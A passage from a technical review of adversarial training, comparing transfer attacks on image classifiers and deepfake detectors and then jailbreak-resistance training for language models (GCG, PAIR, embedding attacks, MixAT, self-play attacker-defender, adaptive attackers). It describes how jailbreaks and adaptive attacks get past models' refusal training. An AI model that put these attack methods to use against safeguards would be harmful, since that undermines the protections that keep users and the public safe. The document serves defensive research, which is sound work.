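On the familiar dataset, adversarial training helped a lot, and training on attacks from several architectures reduced the error under attacks from a different architecture (from 34.2% to 14.4%). But the test attacks came from undefended versions of the same five detectors, and the training attacks seem to have come from those architectures too. A detector trained on several architectures had therefore probably been trained on attacks from the attacker's architecture. When that architecture is new to the defence, 34.2% is a better guide to the error.

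Serrano and colleagues call the same-architecture case on the familiar dataset "white box". That is accurate for an undefended detector, where the source and target are the same network. Adversarial training changes the target's weights, so the test becomes a transfer attack from an undefended model with the same architecture. They did not compute attacks from the defended weights, so the 1.1% does not measure robustness to an attacker who has them.

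The training attacks were also fixed. The team first trained the undefended detectors, then built training sets of 80% clean and 20% attacked images and trained each defended detector on them from scratch. By this account, even the strategy called PGD is grey-box adversarial training. The table compares attacks from one source architecture with attacks from several, and doesn't test whether either is better than attacking the detector's current weights during training.

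The detectors seem to have partly learned to recognise particular attacks. After training on PGD from their own architecture, they misclassified at most 0.3% of images attacked with PGD from the undefended twin. They misclassified 7% to 43% of images attacked with FGSM from the same twin, depending on the detector. FGSM is the weaker attack here, since it fooled undefended detectors of other architectures 56.5% of the time, compared with 89.8% for PGD. A network that had become robust to changes of this size should resist FGSM at least as well as PGD.

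### Attacks on unfamiliar images

On Celeb-DF-V2, the same training was nearly useless. Every detector in the table, defended or not, misclassified more than half the images on average, which is worse than random guessing.

The attacked images in these columns are new to both sides, but the attacker's source models trained on FaceForensics++, as the detectors did, so the columns don't describe an attacker with different training data. Undefended detectors do worse on new images even without an attack. The chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real image is 95.4% on FaceForensics++ and 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2. Serrano and colleagues appear to count every attacked image that a detector gets wrong, so some of these errors would have happened without the attack.

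Ordinary difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Adversarial training slightly improved the detectors' scores on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images, to between 81.7% and 82.9%, while many of the defended detectors did worse under attack. For the clearest evidence, the team trained on two attacks generated with the detector's own architecture and tested on a third. The next table gives the error under the third attack when it is generated with a different architecture, so both the attack method and the attacker's model are new to the defence.

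| Omitted attack | Familiar dataset, undefended | Familiar dataset, defended | New dataset, undefended | New dataset, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.8% | 39.5% | 66.7% | 72.9% |
| FGSM | 56.5% | 38.9% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| FPBA | 59.9% | 39.9% | 51.5% | 66.2% |

The defence works against a new attack on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images it made all three attacks more effective. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfit to the traces attacks leave on one dataset. The discrepancy bound for ensemble training allows for this, since a new dataset changes the attacked images even if the attack stays the same.

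### DUMB and DUMBer

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) introduced the test design in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They sorted transfer attacks into eight cases by whether the attacker and the defender have the same data source, the same architecture and the same class balance. To create these cases, they trained undefended classifiers on three tasks: telling cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. The images came from Bing or Google, each network used one of three architectures, and the rarer class made up between 20% and 50% of the training images.

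Attacks transferred much less well between different architectures. Cruder methods, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, beat gradient attacks in roughly a quarter to a third of the comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. An attacker could also disguise an image from the class that was rare in training more easily than one from the common class.

In that study, a source that matched the target on all three counts was the target itself, so the case was correctly called "white-box". *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) added nine kinds of adversarial training but kept the undefended sources and the name "white-box", which Serrano and colleagues then adopted.

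DUMBer has 240 target models for each task and about 130,000 evaluations. Its FGSM and PGD training attacks had a budget of 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10. Most of the training strategies used attacks made in advance. Only adaptive training made new attacks during training and gradually raised the budget, so it is the closest to white-box adversarial training.

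Marchiori and colleagues score a defence by the proportion of successful attacks it prevents. If $S_0$ is an attack's success rate on the undefended model and $S_1$ its rate on the defended one, the mitigation rate is

$$\frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}$$

Adaptive training did best overall. It reached 96.7% against one group of attacks on the bicycle task and often exceeded 60% against attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time. Training on attacks from other architectures also did well.

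In 20.5% of the evaluations, however, the mitigation rate was negative, which means that adversarial training made the attack more successful. Of these failures, 72.5% involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than a fifth of the time, where a small absolute increase can produce a large negative rate. An attack that goes from 2% success to 3%, for example, scores −50%. When the original attack succeeded more than 40% of the time, failures were rare and the average loss was less than 6%.

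Averaging these ratios can reverse the result. Suppose training cuts one attack's success from 20% to 10% and raises another's from 80% to 100%. The average mitigation rate is +12.5%, although average success has risen from 50% to 55%. Serrano and colleagues report a similar reversal in the deepfake benchmark for PGD training on the detector's own architecture. In the case where the dataset and the architecture both differ, average mitigation was 10.2%, although average attack success rose from 55.8% to 59.9%.

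DUMBer's failures depend on the attacker's architecture. Marchiori and colleagues report the highest failure rates, 32.0% and 28.7%, for two cases in which the attacker's model differs from the target in both architecture and class balance. But those figures are shares of all failures, and the two cases make up half of the gradient-attack tests. A fairer comparison accounts for the number of tests. Eight of the 24 possible sources for each target share its architecture, and they account for a third of the tests but only 18.7% of the failures. If the overall failure rate of 20.5% applies to these tests, training backfired in about 11.5% of those with a matching architecture and 25% of those with a different one.

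Changing the data made almost no difference to how often adversarial training backfired. Source models trained on the other search engine's pictures accounted for half of the tests and 48.1% of the failures. Pictures of cats from Bing and Google are probably much more alike than deepfakes made by different methods, which would explain why a new dataset was much more harmful in the deepfake benchmark. On telling men from women, the hardest of the three tasks, however, mitigation dropped markedly when the data came from the other search engine.

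### Defended models as sources

Both benchmarks tested defended networks only against attacks crafted on undefended ones. Real attackers can also craft attacks on adversarially trained networks, since RobustBench offers dozens for download.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured how much the choice of source model matters on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. With undefended sources, most attacks barely worked on defended targets. TREMBA, which combines source models with queries, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images and an adversarially trained one on 3.6%. Switching to adversarially trained sources raised attack success by an average of 6.42 percentage points against four defended targets, but lowered it by 35.19 points against the undefended ResNet-50.

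The gains start from very low success rates. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the source's skip connections, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against the defended Swin-L. BASES, which also uses queries, had the highest success rate against that network, at 12.55%, up from 1.26%. Its defended sources included Swin-B, a smaller version of the target that the same researchers had trained. Even so, BASES succeeded about half as often as AutoAttack does with the target's own weights (26.0%).

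One attack, LGV, gained little from a defended source. It first trains the source further at a high learning rate, which can destroy the robustness that made it useful. Djilani and colleagues found that this training reduced the source's accuracy under AutoAttack to 0%, while the variants that GHOST made from the same network kept 51.5% on average.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a much more dramatic result. It uses four small ImageNet architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version. Its attack, MIG, adds up gradients over copies of the image ranging from nearly black to the original brightness, and carries momentum from step to step. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images. The clean figures are averages over the same targets.

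| Source of the attack | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Undefended models | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Defended models | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that robust models are surprisingly fragile against attacks crafted on other robust models. However, they attacked the defended models with a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. Under white-box PGD, the accuracy of these models had already dropped to between 3% and 13% at 5/255, so there was hardly any robustness left to lose at 16/255. The attacks crafted on undefended models had failed to expose weaknesses that were there, which makes the 48.1% the misleading number in this table.

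### How far the results conflict

In the third large comparison, Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the standard budgets. The next table compares the three studies. Where it has two figures, they are the shares of images that the targets misclassified, first with undefended sources and then with defended ones. For Fenaux and colleagues, the defended source is the one with median robustness.

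| Study | Attack budget | Defended targets | Undefended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 51.9% → 86.8% | 67.1% → 73.4% |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | attack success up 6.4 points | attack success down 35.2 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 14.8% → 21.3% | 77.4% → 26.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 30.0% → 32.6% | 57.4% → 32.4% |

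In all three, attacks built on defended source models worked better against defended targets than attacks built on undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues' averages include some attacks that hardly work, whereas a real attacker would choose the best. Their defended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 12.3% of clean images. The best attack from undefended sources raised that error by 4.6 percentage points, and the best from a defended source raised it by 17.2.

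Djilani and colleagues offer the best evidence of why this happens. They compared the gradients of source and target models on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of defended targets aligned more closely with those of defended sources, even when the architectures were very different. Awad and colleagues examined which pixels determined each network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, a defended network relied on the head, body and legs, while an undefended one relied on feather texture and background. This finding fits the same explanation, but it rests on a few examples.

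Fenaux and colleagues also reported that, among defended sources, a source's robustness has no clear connection with how well its attacks transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten to attack the others. The correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten sources, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because it compared only defended sources, the result doesn't conflict with the difference between defended and undefended sources that the same study found.

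The studies' results differ mainly on undefended targets, where defended sources helped the attack in Awad and colleagues' study but did badly in the other two. Earlier work by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, suggests that the source's level of robustness may be one reason. They used publicly available ResNet-50 sources with different levels of robustness to try to make other networks give a particular wrong answer, with a budget of 16/255. Against an undefended VGG16, the success rate was 40.0% from an ordinary source, 78.8% from a slightly robust one and 62.4% from a more robust one. Against defended targets, success kept rising with the source's robustness.

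Springer and colleagues think that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile details that ordinary networks rely on. An attack built on it therefore doesn't alter those details, although altering them is the easiest way to fool an ordinary target. In their view, an attack built on a slightly robust network alters some of those details as well as some of the sturdier features that robust networks use.

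The sources in *Defense That Attacks* were only mildly robust, with 7% to 14% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, whereas the source that Djilani and colleagues used for most attacks was among the stronger ones on RobustBench, so the source's robustness could explain the different results. The results from Fenaux and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because the least robust of their three main defended sources was also the worst at attacking undefended models on both datasets. The attack budget could be the real cause, since the two studies in which defended sources helped against undefended models both allowed 16/255. None of these studies varied the attack budget and the source's robustness together, so the question is open.

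For a developer, the studies' disagreement matters less than their agreement that a defended network needs to be tested against attacks from other defended networks. The 14.4% error in the deepfake benchmark comes only from attacks built on undefended networks, so the true error under transfer attacks could be much higher.

### Whether to hide the defence

If attackers do best by matching the target, an owner might gain by not revealing whether a model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game in which the owner picks a defended or an undefended model and the attacker picks a source. For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks they tested, the targets' error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

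| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The owner should defend the model, since leaving it undefended risks an error of 85.6%. The attacker can work this out and will use a defended source, so keeping the choice secret gains the owner nothing. On ImageNet, however, an owner who kept the choice secret and deployed an undefended model about 12% of the time would lower the expected error by 0.18 percentage points, if the attacker could choose among all nine attacks.

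## The same choice in training language models

TransferBreaker's developers could attack either the public base model or the private model in training. Developers who train a language model to refuse harmful requests have a similar choice. The attack is usually a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. It can also be a direct change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The developer can compute attacks on the current weights, take them from a fixed collection, or have another language model write them. That second model can stay frozen or train alongside the model it attacks.

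The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so the figure means little without a measure of how useful the model still is.

### Attacks on the current weights

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests, introduced an early method called R2D2. It uses GCG, an attack that adds a string of text to the request and uses gradients to find changes to the string that make a harmful answer more likely. A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and repeats these steps:

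1. Draw eight attacks at random and improve each with five GCG steps on the current weights.
2. Update the weights to make refusals of these prompts more likely and harmful answers less likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
3. Return the improved attacks to the pool, and after every 50 updates reset a fifth of the pool.

Like ATTA, R2D2 continues old attacks on new weights, so in practice it is white-box training with a saved starting point. Its attacks become outdated more easily, because training refines each one only about once every 22 weight updates. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use a second language model to rewrite the request.

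GCG is slow because text is made of separate tokens (words or parts of words), which can't be changed in small steps. But a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which the developer can change gradually. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore adapted PGD training to embeddings. The attack takes ten steps, changing each token's embedding within a set limit to make a chosen harmful answer more likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse the altered request. The main version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. An attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Both methods attack the current model, so the difference comes from changing embeddings instead of tokens.

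The altered embeddings rarely match any real text, so this training helps against jailbreaks only if robustness carries over from embeddings to prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it often does, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial explanation. In a simplified model, a bound on the error under text attacks falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

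### Prompts made elsewhere

It is simpler to train on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which doesn't change as the model learns. Neel Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023 with poor results, according to Mazeika and colleagues. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed set, pairing each of 100 harmful requests with disguised versions from public jailbreak collections. The original model refuses the plain request, and training teaches it to respond to the disguised versions in the same way.

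Han and colleagues mainly compare two ways of producing the answers used in training. The standard method generates refusals once and trains the model to copy them. In their method, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a frozen copy, shown only the plain request, scores them. Both methods use the same fixed attacks, so the comparison can't show whether attacks made on the current model would work better.

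*MixAT* (2025) combines borrowed text with white-box attacks. Another language model first rewords the harmful requests using 40 persuasion strategies. For each batch, the developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose at random between the reworded requests and the plain ones, with equal probability.
2. Compute an embedding attack on the current weights, starting from the chosen text.
3. Train the model to refuse the result, and train it on ordinary conversations as well.

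This is partly grey-box training. Rewording the request starts the embedding attack in a part of the embedding space that small changes to the plain request might not reach. The attack then adapts to the model from there.

### Changing only the source

*MixAT* also tests a static version in which the developer makes every training attack on the original model, before its weights change. The kinds of attack stay the same, so the test directly compares attack sources. It used 40 HarmBench requests and seven kinds of attack, including simply asking. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. XSTest measures how many harmless but harmful-sounding questions the model answers, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 100.

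| Model and training attacks | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, none | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, reworded requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 54.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT attacks on the original model | 25.0% | 73.6% | 56.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT attacks on the current model | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| Llama3-8B, none | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama3-8B, reworded requests only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 58.6 |
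| Llama3-8B, MixAT attacks on the original model | 55.0% | 56.0% | 61.0 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT attacks on the current model | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |

Training on attacks against the current model gave better protection in both cases, as it usually does for image classifiers under white-box attack. The difference on Zephyr is only four requests out of 40, which could easily be chance. The difference on Llama is twelve requests, which is less likely to be chance. Still, repeated tests can vary a lot at middling levels of robustness. When *MixAT* attacked the same CAT-trained Zephyr three times, the overall attack success rates were 70%, 40% and 55%.

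Some of the extra protection on Llama may also come from a general tendency to refuse. The model trained on current attacks refused 60% of the harmless XSTest questions, while the static version refused 44%. That difference is uncertain too, since three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr gave XSTest scores from 62.8% to 88.4%.

The rows for reworded requests change both the source and the kind of attack, so they can't isolate the effect of the source, but they do show that training on borrowed text alone was not enough. Training on embedding attacks alone did no better on Zephyr, where at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests after equally long training. Adding embedding attacks to the reworded requests raised Zephyr's training time from 2 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours on two A100s. *MixAT* gives no training time for the static version, so we don't know how much computation that version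 would save.

The developer can also save computation by attacking a smaller copy of the model. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the neurons from certain layers, computed attacks on the pruned copy, and trained the full model on them. This reduced the computation per training step by about 20%. Combined with a more efficient way to update the defence, the saving averaged 29.6%, with a loss of robustness they describe as moderate. They studied language models that classify text, so the trade-off may differ for models that write answers.

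### Training the attacker too

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, made one model play both attacker and defender. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Leave half of each kind unchanged, and have the model rewrite the rest as attacks.
2. Have the same model answer all the requests as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
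3. Use a separate judge model to decide whether each request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.
4. Reward the defender for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests, give the attacker the opposite reward, and update the shared weights.

The attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

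In self-play, the attacks come from the current weights, but not through a gradient with respect to the input. The attacker learns from the defender's replies, as someone with only query access could. Self-play is therefore neither clearly white-box nor clearly grey-box. It resembles white-box training in one important respect: the attacks change as the defender improves.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If some prompt still got an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by always refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof assumes the judge's verdicts are correct and doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

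They compared self-play with "defender-only" training, which uses the plain requests without adversarial rewriting, although they describe it as training against static attacks. Both methods also used ordinary conversations in training to preserve usefulness. The next table gives attack success on two fixed sets of jailbreaks.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender-only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender-only | HarmBench, self-play |
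|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Self-play did clearly better than defender-only training on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, but made little difference on HarmBench. The resulting models were similarly useful. On Llama, for example, the self-play model answered 93.6% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 94.1% for the defender-only model.

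Without the conversation data, self-play had a larger advantage over defender-only training, but both made the models much worse at following ordinary instructions. The 14B model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0% with self-play and to 22.5% with defender-only training.

Self-play also provided 50% more training samples than defender-only training, and on Llama it took 2 hours 43 minutes on four H200 graphics cards, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes. The experiment shows some benefit from adding the model's own attacks, but it doesn't show that they are better than attacks from other sources, because the defender-only model trained on no jailbreaks.

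There is better evidence that a changing opponent produces more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Researchers have used similar methods against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Wang and colleagues trained against it with adversarial reinforcement learning and a population of models.

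### Fixed prompts and attackers that adapt

Tests of language models often use a fixed list of jailbreaks, which a developer can easily run on every version of a model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a real attacker can read a refusal and revise the next attempt. Doing so requires only sending prompts and reading replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

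*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same models. Its adaptive test used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each combination of model and defence. The models had either ordinary safety training alone or one of two further defences, BCT and ACT. BCT trains the model to copy its earlier refusals, and ACT trains it to process a disguised request internally the same way it would process the plain version. The table gives attack success on harmful requests held out from training.

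| Model and defence | Fixed templates | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 12.2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BCT | 0.0% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ACT | 4.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no added defence | 62.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 18.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT | 0.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no added defence | 63.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BCT | 51.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ACT | 2.4% | 14% |

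The trained attacker almost always succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even though testing on fixed templates alone would have made the model look fairly safe. But the trained attacker did worse than the templates against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, so even an adaptive attack can miss weaknesses that a simple one finds.

Han and colleagues also trained a new attacker against each defended model. Their method stopped about 99% of the new attacker's attacks on held-out requests, even though the defence had trained only on fixed prompts. Training on borrowed prompts can therefore give real protection, at least against an attacker built on a 7-billion-parameter model with limited training.

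The other comparisons used weaker tests. *MixAT* used GCG and three other attacks that optimized their prompts against each defended model, but none was designed to exploit a weakness of the defence. Liu and colleagues used only fixed prompts to compare self-play with defender-only training. They ran attacks that respond to the target only on the original and self-play models. Self-play reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The success rate of a multi-turn attack fell only from 76% to 66%.

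### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Prompts have no agreed perturbation budget. The natural limit for GCG is the length of the added string, and for embedding attacks it is the distance each embedding may move. Xhonneux and colleagues set that distance separately for each model, at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. There is no obvious way to measure how much a reworded request has changed.

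*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on added strings of one length can protect against strings quadratically longer. But a low loss on every small embedding change doesn't bound the loss on a reworded request, because the new wording's embedding may lie far outside the region used in training. The inequality that relates transferred attacks to the worst case on images holds only when both stay within the same budget.

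Allowing only small changes to an image also usually keeps its correct label the same. Rewriting a prompt can change what it asks for, and a harmless answer may then be correct. Liu and colleagues reward their attacker for rewriting requests without changing whether they are harmful. The attacker trained against a frozen defender still did this only about 60% of the time by the end of training.

An attacker's options also depend on how the owner offers the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that embedding attacks require full access to the model, whereas services that keep the weights private usually accept only text. An attacker limited to text can still query the model, and PAIR often needs fewer than 20 queries, far below any limit a public chatbot could reasonably set. PubDef's assumption that owners can stop query attacks is therefore much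 harder to justify for chatbots than for a malware filter.

Transfer attacks are still possible, and one result resembles the findings on defended image classifiers. *MixAT* tested a CAT-trained Llama model on prompts that the TAP attack had generated against three versions of Zephyr. Prompts generated against the undefended Zephyr succeeded 17.5% of the time, and those against the MixAT-trained version 20%. Prompts generated against the CAT-trained version succeeded 47.5% of the time, almost as often as those generated against the Llama model itself (50%).
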